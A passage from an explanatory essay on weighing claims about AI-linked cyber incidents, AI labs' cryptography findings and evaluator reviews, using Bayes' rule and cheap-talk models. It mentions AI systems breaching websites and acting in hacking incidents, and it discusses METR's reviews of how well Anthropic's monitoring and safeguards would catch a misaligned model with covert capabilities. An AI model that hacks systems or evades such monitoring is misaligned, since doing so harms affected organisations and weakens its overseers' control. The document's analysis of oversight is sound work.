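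They may have used AI anyway. Politico noted that most people who attack or defend computers increasingly do. Sekoia's decoy systems also recorded someone using a new exploit against Danfoss controllers. People were writing exploits long before AI could, so this neither points to an agent nor rules one out. Whether Marcus was right depends on what "facilitated by agents" means. If it covers a hacker who asked an AI tool for some code, the claim could easily be true but would matter little, as with the ransomware gangs in the MIT Sloan paper. If it means that agents found the refrigerators and broke into them, Marcus offered no evidence for it.

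Outsiders could not be sure who the hackers were, either. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, reported on 4 November that two pro-Russian groups had claimed the attacks without proving they were responsible. Such claims build a group's reputation whether or not they are true. Five days later, according to Sekoia, the French authorities blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Marchive (2026), in *Piratage des systèmes de réfrigération*, described that day's news more cautiously, reporting that prosecutors had opened a judicial investigation whose targets included the Guard's hackers. Prosecutors can investigate a suspect without enough evidence to convict, so "France blames Iran" is somewhat stronger than Marchive's account.

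### Lawson's four tactics

The day after Marcus's post appeared, Sean Lawson, who had studied cyber-doom scenarios fifteen years earlier, used it as a case study. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) describes four tactics that can make a threat seem larger or more certain than the evidence shows.

Conflation means treating several different threats as one. Marcus listed the refrigeration attack alongside deepfakes, a Latin American "Cybercartel" and AI agents that access bank accounts. The combined threat looks bigger than any of its parts. It is also harder to respond to, because a supermarket with an exposed refrigerator and a voter who has seen a fake video need different kinds of help.

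Strategic ambiguity means wording a claim so loosely that readers fill in the meaning themselves. Lawson's example is the phrase "may have been facilitated by agents". Readers who already fear AI are likely to take it as an accusation, while the author can point to "may" if nobody finds an agent.

Appropriation means using fear caused by one event to warn about a different danger. Lawson calls an Associated Press story on the French attack a textbook case. The reporters wrote that it was unclear whether the attack had involved AI, then cited a computer engineer, Varun Chandrasekaran, who said that advances in AI had contributed to a rise in such incidents. He also suggested that an AI lab's experiment might have caused the attack.

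Determinism means presenting a future disaster as certain. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe. The companies expected it within six to twelve months, most likely as a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Lawson objects that journalists then treat the scenario itself as evidence, reasoning that serious people are worried about it.

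Honest writers do some of these things too, such as writing "may" when the facts are uncertain. Marcus, however, had no evidence for the claim he hedged. Chandrasekaran had slightly more to go on, because OpenAI had breached an Australian health department's website the month before, which made a lab accident conceivable. But the hackers in France changed the refrigerators' alarm settings so that maintenance staff would not notice for hours, which looks more like sabotage than a test that went wrong. The companies in the Axios story at least gave a deadline, so anyone can check by October 2027 whether the catastrophe they predicted happened.

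Lawson also has a position to defend, and sometimes uses the tactics he describes. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) criticises officials who used the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks to warn that AI would cause the next such attack. He then argues that exaggerated warnings about technology were one reason the country missed the 2001 attacks. This argument also uses the memory of the attacks to make a point about AI, and its causal claim would be very hard to test.

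### A week of outages

A month after the refrigerators failed, several large American organisations had outages within a week of each other. The table gives the causes that companies and officials named, mostly as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). News reports differ by a day on when Microsoft's outage began.

| Date in November | What failed | Stated cause |
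|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Microsoft's email and other workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix, which caused a failure during a server upgrade |
| 13 | The air traffic network, which stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours | New fibre-optic cable carried more data than an older system could handle |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase's payments, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
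| 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 | A classified communications network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

Many people suspected that an attack had caused the outages. Price and Cooper (2026), in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*, quoted the right-wing activist Laura Loomer, who called the outages "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and gave no evidence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that hackers, criminals or another country had caused any of them.

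Other members of the government were less helpful. After thousands of people had been unable to fly, President Trump said "It's fine", according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026). The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in an interview that his officials saw no connection. Mullin then quoted an unnamed technology expert who had told him, "I believe it's the SI". SI, short for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI. An anonymous person's belief, given without reasons, is almost no evidence, but viewers heard it from the official responsible for protecting the country's networks.

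### When "no evidence" is informative

"No evidence" can mean that somebody searched and found nothing, or that nobody has searched. A doctor who says there is no evidence of a broken bone tells the patient much more after an X-ray than before one. The phrase is informative if the speaker looked in the right place, an attack would probably have left traces there, and the speaker would have reported them.

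By this standard, the companies' explanations were better evidence than Rubio's assurance. Engineers usually have to find out what broke before they can fix it, so a wrong diagnosis would probably have left the service down. JPMorgan Chase blamed a specific cause, a software bug, rather than only saying it had found no attacker. However, an attacker can trigger a bug on purpose, and the companies did not publish the technical records that would rule this out.

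Rubio spoke in Manila on 17 November, the day Apple's and the NSA's systems failed, so nobody could have finished investigating those two failures. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, gave a more useful answer to a House committee the next day. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Clayton describing the outages as separate and unconnected with any state, "after a great deal of diligence" and "based on what we know today". Clayton was claiming that officials had looked for a connection, while allowing that their conclusion might change. But state hackers can stay hidden in a network for years, so a few days of searching could rule out a clumsy attack much more reliably than a careful one.

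Rubio and Clayton both had reasons to be reassuring, since blaming a foreign government would have been awkward just before Trump met the leaders of China and Russia. Support from people with different interests is therefore stronger evidence. Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired as head of the federal cybersecurity agency in 2020, said on television that all the available evidence pointed away from a connection. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the evidence pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems, not malicious activity". Warner could easily have used any signs of a cover-up to attack the administration.

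The denials also covered several different things. A company can rule out an attack by searching its own logs for signs of intruders. Ruling out a connection between the outages requires comparing records from several organisations, which probably only the government could do. To rule out AI, a company has to check whether an AI tool wrote or approved the change that failed, as Kiro did in Amazon's outage a year earlier. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", but the other companies gave AP no further details. The public therefore had better grounds for believing that hackers had not caused the outages than that AI had played no part.

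The number of systems that failed in one week is weak evidence that the failures were linked. Large organisations often have outages, and after Microsoft's outage made the news and the country's flights stopped, reporters also covered problems that might otherwise have received little attention, such as trouble signing in to the Marriott hotel chain's website.

On 24 November news organisations reported that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. AP cited an unnamed source. Rubio's statement was about the outages, so the breach doesn't contradict it. But the public learned of a real attack on the government from a leak, which gave sceptics some reason not to be reassured by official silence.

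### The link through rushed repairs

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. In October researchers, many of them using AI tools, had disclosed so many serious software flaws that people in cybersecurity called the month "Black October". Once a repair is published, attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was, and Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this. Owners of vulnerable systems therefore have to install repairs quickly, which leaves less time to test whether their older equipment will still work afterwards. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that the tools for detecting flaws had improved dramatically, but the means of correcting them had not kept up.

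Clayton said AI had helped researchers find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and that some NSA systems did "not come back up" after staff repaired them. The agency called the same event "scheduled routine maintenance", which sounds less dramatic. Both descriptions can be accurate if staff installed an urgent repair during planned maintenance.

The evidence that security upgrades caused the other outages is much thinner. Officials traced the air traffic failure to the replacement of old copper wire, which has no obvious connection with AI. Microsoft had begun installing its faulty network fix in the summer, before Black October, and didn't explain what the fix was for. Neither JPMorgan Chase nor Apple said that a security repair was involved. AI helped find a serious flaw in Java, another programming language, but the official warning came only on 17 November, too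 late to explain most of the failures. Clayton nevertheless told Fox Business that the government believed security upgrades had caused the incidents, a claim that went beyond what most of the organisations had reported.

The rushed-repairs explanation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the outages were unrelated. If rushed repairs caused several of them, those outages had a common cause, even if it was not an attacker. Vasant Dhar, also of New York University, complained to ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

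Some headlines tied the outages to AI even more strongly. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) appeared the day after Apple's outage, and its title presents AI as the cause, leaving open only whether such outages will continue. The title of *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) is strategically ambiguous, since the bracketed "AI?" suggests a link without asserting one. The article's summary said that the outages weren't attacks and added, "That's the scary part." This is partly reasonable, because an organisation can stop attackers but still has to install repairs. But the same reasoning also lets a writer treat the absence of an attack as a further reason for alarm.

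### The cryptography announcement

On 2 December three American agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and banks, websites and phones depend on it. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models.

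They did not say which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. NIST, the American standards agency, chose the methods in those standards to withstand future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

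The government's messages seemed to conflict. In the joint announcement, the three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day the NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the danger is serious but most attackers cannot yet exploit it. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working method, which is a much greater risk for a government that needs to keep a secret for thirty years than for a shopper whose card expires in three.

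### Why outsiders could believe it

The discovery was real. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that it was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. This was the best evidence the public had, because the agency employs people who can follow the mathematics and had no product to promote. A mathematical weakness is also unusually easy to confirm for someone who has seen it. They can work through the argument or try the attack on a small example, without having to trust an informant or guess at anyone's intentions.

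Other evidence also supported the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, and each would have risked a lot by supporting a false claim from the other. They also promised to move their own systems years ahead of schedule, which will cost them money, although they would have had to do it eventually and outsiders can't yet check whether they will keep the promise. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind several of the new standards, so outsiders could see that it was doing serious work in the field. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers, presumably so that readers wouldn't conclude that those standards were broken too.

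None of this told the public how bad the weaknesses were. A new and valid method might make a code a thousand times faster to break, but a code that would have taken a trillion years to break would still take a billion. The companies' phrase "not an immediate threat" could describe that case or one in which a well-funded state might break the code within two years.

### What the secrecy protected

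Withholding the method is easy to justify, because an attacker could use it against everyone who had not yet switched. Withholding the names of the algorithms is less clearly justified. Naming one would tell hostile researchers where to look, and knowing that a weakness exists makes it much easier to find. But an organisation with thousands of old systems can't replace them all at once, and without the names it doesn't know which to replace first. The secrecy therefore harms small organisations more than it harms the two labs, which know what they need to fix.

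The companies gave less explanation for withholding the timing. Exact dates might help a rival estimate how much effort the discovery took. They would also let outsiders check whether the labs had told the government "promptly," and how long the government had waited before warning anyone else. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have had its own use for an unpublished weakness. Nothing public suggests that this delayed the warning, but no one can check without knowing the dates.

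In April Anthropic had partly solved this problem by publishing hashes of some of the documents it withheld about Claude Mythos Preview's findings. The December statement included no hashes. A hash would not have helped an attacker, and it would have let the public check at least some of the statement's claims after the danger had passed.

The Rupture Brief objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. Anthropic and OpenAI presented the arrangement as responsible disclosure, and acknowledged consulting the government closely "on what to disclose and when". Both descriptions fit the facts. The labs also used their statement to argue about policy, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That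 view may be right, but it is convenient for companies under pressure to slow down, and the existence of the weaknesses does not prove it.

### Headlines and bitcoin

Several journalists reported more than the companies had said. In their statement, the companies said that researchers had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while "testing unreleased models". The title of MacDonald (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*, omits "some" and credits the models with the discovery. Constantin (2026) also credits the models, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The models very probably did much of the work, since the tests were meant to measure their ability in cryptography, but the companies did not describe how the work was divided.

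Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, erred slightly in the other direction, toward reassurance. The article's summary says the companies' statement "strongly suggests that a cryptography apocalypse is not imminent". That reading is reasonable, but it rests entirely on the word of the two companies, which gave no estimate of how long the affected systems would remain safe. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, stayed closer to the facts by leading with what the companies had promised to do.

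Bitcoin traders had even less information, because the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected elliptic curves, the mathematics bitcoin uses to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders may have taken "no immediate threat to the public" to mean that bitcoin was safe, then reconsidered. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That was reassuring for banks, but RSA uses different mathematics, so the question remained open for bitcoin. If the report was accurate, it also narrowed the search for hostile researchers.

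### Secret evidence, then and now

As with the American claims about Iraq, officials asked the public to accept a threat based on evidence they would not show, and they controlled which parts became public. British support is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because the British government also backed the claims about Iraq.

A British mathematician who receives an attack on an algorithm can test it without trusting the Americans, whereas an ally who received a summary of the intelligence on Iraq could not easily test an informant's story or a guess about Saddam Hussein's intentions. Other researchers may also rediscover the weaknesses, and the companies could publish their methods without much risk after the move to new standards.

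The Bush administration removed caveats from the intelligence it released, whereas the agencies and companies in December 2026 included the main caveat, that there was no immediate threat, in their announcements. Adopting the new standards was also a much smaller undertaking than going to war. NIST had already recommended them because of quantum computers, so an organisation that adopts them early has lost little if the weaknesses turn out to be minor. Unlike the case for war, the case for acting on the warning was therefore good even for someone who suspected that the NSA had overstated it.

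## How to weigh a claim from a party that stands to gain

Hardly anyone outside a few companies and agencies could check the December cryptography announcement, so most people had to judge it by who made it. A speaker's interest matters a great deal for some claims and very little for others, and economists have learned a lot about how to tell the two kinds apart.

### Evidence and testimony

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is the ad hominem fallacy. AISLE had a product to sell when it reported that cheap models could find the flaws Anthropic had credited Mythos with finding. A reader found a weakness in AISLE's test, and that criticism would be equally valid if AISLE had nothing to sell.

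When Anthropic says that Cathedral never reached Claude's model weights, outsiders have only the company's testimony. How strong that evidence is depends on what the company would have said if Cathedral had reached the weights.

Most claims mix parts that readers can check with parts they must take on trust. Even a test that anyone can repeat may be the one favourable result out of ten, and only the people who ran the other nine would know. This is probably part of why Barnes and Bero could not identify the tobacco-funded reviews by their quality. A speaker's interest therefore matters when judging what they may have left out, but it doesn't make a correct calculation wrong.

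### How far a statement should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the statement is if the threat is real than if it is not. Suppose informed people give a newly reported threat a 20 per cent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 4. A vendor that raises the alarm for 90 per cent of real threats and 60 per cent of false ones then raises it for this one. The ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or a 27 per cent chance.

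Suppose a company would rather keep everyone calm. It admits to a threat 50 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 5 per cent of the time when it is not, perhaps because a cautious lawyer insisted. An admission is therefore 10 times as likely when the threat is real, and it raises the probability of a real threat from 20 to 71 per cent. In 100 imaginary cases, 20 of them real, the company would admit to 10 of the real threats and 4 of the 80 others, so 10 of its 14 admissions would be correct.

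| What happens | Real threats (20) | False ones (80) | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor raises the alarm | 18 | 48 | 18 in 66, or 27% |
| Vendor stays quiet | 2 | 32 | 2 in 34, or 6% |
| Company admits the threat | 10 | 4 | 10 in 14, or 71% |
| Company does not admit it | 10 | 76 | 10 in 86, or 12% |

The vendor warns about 18 of the 20 real threats, far more than the company admits to, so the vendor's silence is quite reassuring. Its warning is weaker evidence only because it also gives so many false alarms.

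A vendor's interest in alarm pushes the likelihood ratio of its warning down towards 1, where the warning is no evidence either way. The ratio would fall below 1 only if the vendor were more likely to warn about a false threat than a real one, which is unlikely. The vendor's interest is therefore a reason to give the warning less weight, but not to conclude that the danger is invented.

In practice nobody knows these percentages, and small changes in them can alter the answer considerably. If the company admitted to false threats 15 per cent of the time instead of 5, its admission would raise the probability only to 45 per cent. AI labs may well be closer to the higher figure, because an alarming disclosure can also advertise a model. A party's record and what it would have lost by staying silent both help with the estimate. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, for example, did the company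 less harm than it seemed to, because the news would soon have come out anyway.

The ratio also applies only to the claim that went against the speaker's interest, so Anthropic's admission that spies had misused Claude does little to support its estimate of how much work Claude did.

Companies sometimes point to costs they have accepted for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfiguration. Amodei responded by citing commercially costly decisions, including strict filters on biology questions and the delay of Mythos, and Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial. These decisions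 are good evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings, but it could still be mistaken about the danger. Calvin and Amodei also each chose their own examples. A fairer assessment would count all the occasions when safety and revenue conflicted, including those when the company chose revenue.

### When two voices count as one

If a second vendor repeats the first one's warning, multiplying the odds by 1.5 again, which raises the probability from 27 to 36 per cent, is correct only if the two vendors make their mistakes independently. Suppose both give false alarms for the same reason, such as a bill in Congress that would pay for their products. When there is no threat, they both warn in the same 60 per cent of cases, and when there is one, they both warn in the same 90 per cent. The second warning then adds no information, and the probability stays at 27 per cent. Someone who treated ten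 such vendors as independent would end up at 94 per cent.

Two vendors that find the same malware on different customers' computers have made two separate observations, even if both stand to gain from reporting it. Agreement is weaker evidence when the parties share a source as well as an incentive, as when Cheney cited a newspaper story that anonymous officials had supplied. Confirmation from a party with different interests is stronger evidence, so Britain's confirmation of the cryptographic weaknesses added more than a third AI company's would have.

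### Why the strongest warning is the vaguest

Bayes' rule takes the speaker's habits as given, but speakers adjust to their audience. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of this. A sender who knows the facts sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it.

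Crawford and Sobel modeled speakers whose interests overlap with the listener's but do not quite match. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts their model with a job interview, where an employer who asks applicants how good they are learns nothing because they all give the same answer.

In a simple model, the severity of a threat is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants a response equal to the severity, and the sender wants one that is 0.05 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would add 0.05 to each one. The receiver would learn to subtract it, the sender would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

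Rough categories remain credible because a sender who exaggerates has to move up a whole category, which overshoots even what the sender wants. With a bias of 1/20, at most three categories can be credible.

| Message | Severity it covers | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The cut-offs are the severities at which two messages serve the sender equally well. At a severity of 0.467, the sender wants a response of 0.517, which is halfway between the response to "medium" (0.30) and the response to "high" (0.733). At any lower severity, "medium" gives the sender a better result than "high", so the sender has no reason to exaggerate.

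For this to hold at every cut-off, each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Three categories therefore need at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of the scale, and dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among them gives widths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Four categories would need at least 1.2, which is more than the whole scale.

The highest alarm is the vaguest message, covering more than half of all possible severities. "High" could mean anything from a problem slightly below average to a catastrophe. The messages still cut the receiver's average squared error by about 81 per cent compared with hearing nothing. If the bias reached a quarter of the scale, no message would carry any information.

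The model also works in reverse. If a sender wants a response 1/20 too low, the most reassuring message covers everything from 0 to 0.53. This is a good reason to ask a company exactly what it means by "no immediate threat" or "limited access".

The model assumes that the receiver knows the direction and size of the sender's bias. This assumption fits a firm that only sells protection better than it fits a lab, which may gain from alarm one week and from calm the next. The model also assumes that the sender faces no penalty for lying. A stock-market prospectus is not cheap talk in this sense, because investors can sue over a false statement. A claim that someone is about to check is not cheap talk either.

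### What silence reveals

Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, in separate 1981 papers, studied parties that hold evidence they can hide but not fake. For example, AI labs might each have a model tested for safety, with scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally common. If every lab kept quiet, customers would assume an average score of 3, so labs with a 4 or 5 would publish. Customers would then assume that the silent labs averaged 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. The average for silent labs would fall to 1.5, those with a 2 would publish, and only labs with a 1 would have any reason to stay silent. An audience that assumes the worst of anyone who withholds evidence can therefore get nearly all of it disclosed without a law.

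The argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a party has any evidence, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that 50 of 100 labs never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't, and that 10 labs got each score from 1 to 5. Labs that scored 1 or 2 can now hide among the untested. The silent group contains 70 labs with an average quality of about 2.6, so a lab that scored 1 looks much better by saying nothing, while a lab that scored 3 still gains by publishing. A lab may also decide not to run the test, so that it has no bad score to hide.

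A claim is much easier to weigh when readers know that evidence is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but their agreement let METR say so. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

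Assuming the worst about the redacted parts would be a mistake here, because Milgrom and Grossman's argument applies only when publishing has no drawback for the publisher except revealing bad news. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping competitors is a plausible drawback of publishing, whether the evidence is flattering or damaging. An outside evaluator who has seen both versions can at least tell readers whether the redactions changed the picture.

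### Advisers with a known bias

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. The vendor and the company from the table of 100 cases illustrate why. Suppose an official will order an expensive shutdown only if the threat is more likely than not. The vendor's alarm raises the probability to 27 per cent and its silence lowers it to 6, so the official does not order the shutdown either way. The company's admission raises the probability to 71 per cent, so the official orders it.

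A more cautious official, who acts on any risk above 10 per cent, is already acting at 20 per cent. If the company admits nothing, the probability falls only to 12 per cent, so the official carries on. Only the vendor's silence would justify stopping. In both cases, the adviser who shares the official's leaning is more useful, because that adviser's disagreement is rare and therefore informative.

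This works only if the official knows the adviser's leaning and the adviser is sometimes willing to go against it. A spokesman who would deny everything whatever the facts is useless to both officials.

### What research on sponsorship and disclosure found

Medicine has the best data on how much a sponsor's interest affects published research. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The corresponding ratio in the reviews of passive smoking was about seven.

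A ratio of 1.34 is a reason to give sponsored studies less weight, but not to dismiss them. Lundh and colleagues did not find sponsored studies worse on most standard measures of quality, and found them better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The slant must come mainly from other sources, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results. Reading the results before the conclusions is an easy precaution, and it would have helped with the MIT Sloan ransomware paper too.

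The usual remedy is to make people declare their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers were paid more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. Those paid for a high estimate suggested about $20 when their interest was undisclosed, and about $24 when they knew the volunteer had been told of it.

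The volunteers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the advisers' added exaggeration, so disclosure left the volunteers worse off and the advisers richer. Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that others felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

A student who guesses the value of some coins once in an experiment differs greatly from a journalist who deals with the same company every month and can remember its mistakes. Later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a payment that created a conflict of interest did so more often when they had to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better on the people who must make it than on their audience. A line at the foot of an article noting that an expert sells security software helps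 only readers who then give the expert's claims less weight, and most readers probably discount them too little.

### Whether outsiders can report what they find

Independent evidence depends partly on whether companies accept it. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports of security flaws. They took the companies from a research firm's product lists, then searched company websites and bug-bounty platforms for their disclosure policies. They found that 36 per cent had no disclosure channel, and only 18 per cent had a policy that mentioned AI risks.

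Which reports companies accept also matters. Policies that addressed AI accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) about 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 45 per cent for harmful output, 27 per cent for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and 17 per cent for hallucinations (false statements by a model).

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents concerned content that AI systems produced, while the companies and academic researchers concentrated on technical flaws. The companies have a partial excuse. A programmer can quickly fix a leaking database, but nobody knows how to stop a language model from ever saying something false, and paying a bounty for every hallucination would be ruinously expensive.

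A company's policies on which reports it accepts affect what it can honestly claim. "We have received no reports of serious harm" is good evidence if the company invites such reports, but very weak evidence if it turns them away. Relatives and doctors are the most likely to notice a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, and a channel designed for reports of stolen data is of little use to them.

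### Same conclusion, different grounds

Outside review can also mislead readers who learn that the reviewer agreed but do not ask why. Anthropic regularly publishes a report rating the dangers of its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August edition raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (harm from models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that had affected an earlier rating on chemical and biological weapons.

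Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment as low and supports that rating with eight claims. These concern the models' limited ability to do harm covertly, how well aligned the models are, and the safeguards that would catch a misaligned model. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

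They gave much less credit to the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have misled most readers. The reassurance may carry over to a stronger model if the risk is low because the safeguards work, but if the risk is low because the models are weak, the reassurance lasts only until they become more capable, which at the current pace could be a few months. The *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

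In two reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but found fault with the case for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

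In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

By the reversed version of Kaufmann's tests, Anthropic's conclusions fell within the plausible range, but the company accepted weaker evidence of safety than it should have. It was probably right each time, though partly for reasons it had not established. That is a milder fault than being wrong, but a company that keeps reaching reassuring conclusions on weak evidence will probably be wrong eventually.

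### How far to trust the evaluator

METR has interests too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts lab staff. It refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a grant-maker whose main funders had invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time.

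These are good reasons to discount METR's testimony when it agrees with Anthropic. They also make its criticisms more credible, because those go against its interest. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's goodwill and wanted above all to keep it would not have called the company's evidence inadequate several times in one year. Gyges's last objection is the most serious, because it does not depend on anyone's friendships. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its regulator, a lab can stop inviting an evaluator, and both sides know this when they negotiate.

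The terms of these reviews vary. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It requested only minor changes and redacted nothing. But a veto affects which reviews are published, and the public may never hear of one that a company blocked.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Free access to expensive models is hard to reconcile with that financial independence.

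Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack for METR, offers a partial solution in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions, and they could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that METR's report on the July attack left out its prompts and code.

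This would turn testimony into evidence that others can check, which is the best answer to Gyges. But it failed in November, when Anthropic redacted most of what had persuaded METR about AI research. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement on that question, so its ties to Anthropic matter more here than they did in August.

### Investigating causes

Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log all such incidents and open the worst ones to independent investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge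 whether the company's planned remedy would address it.

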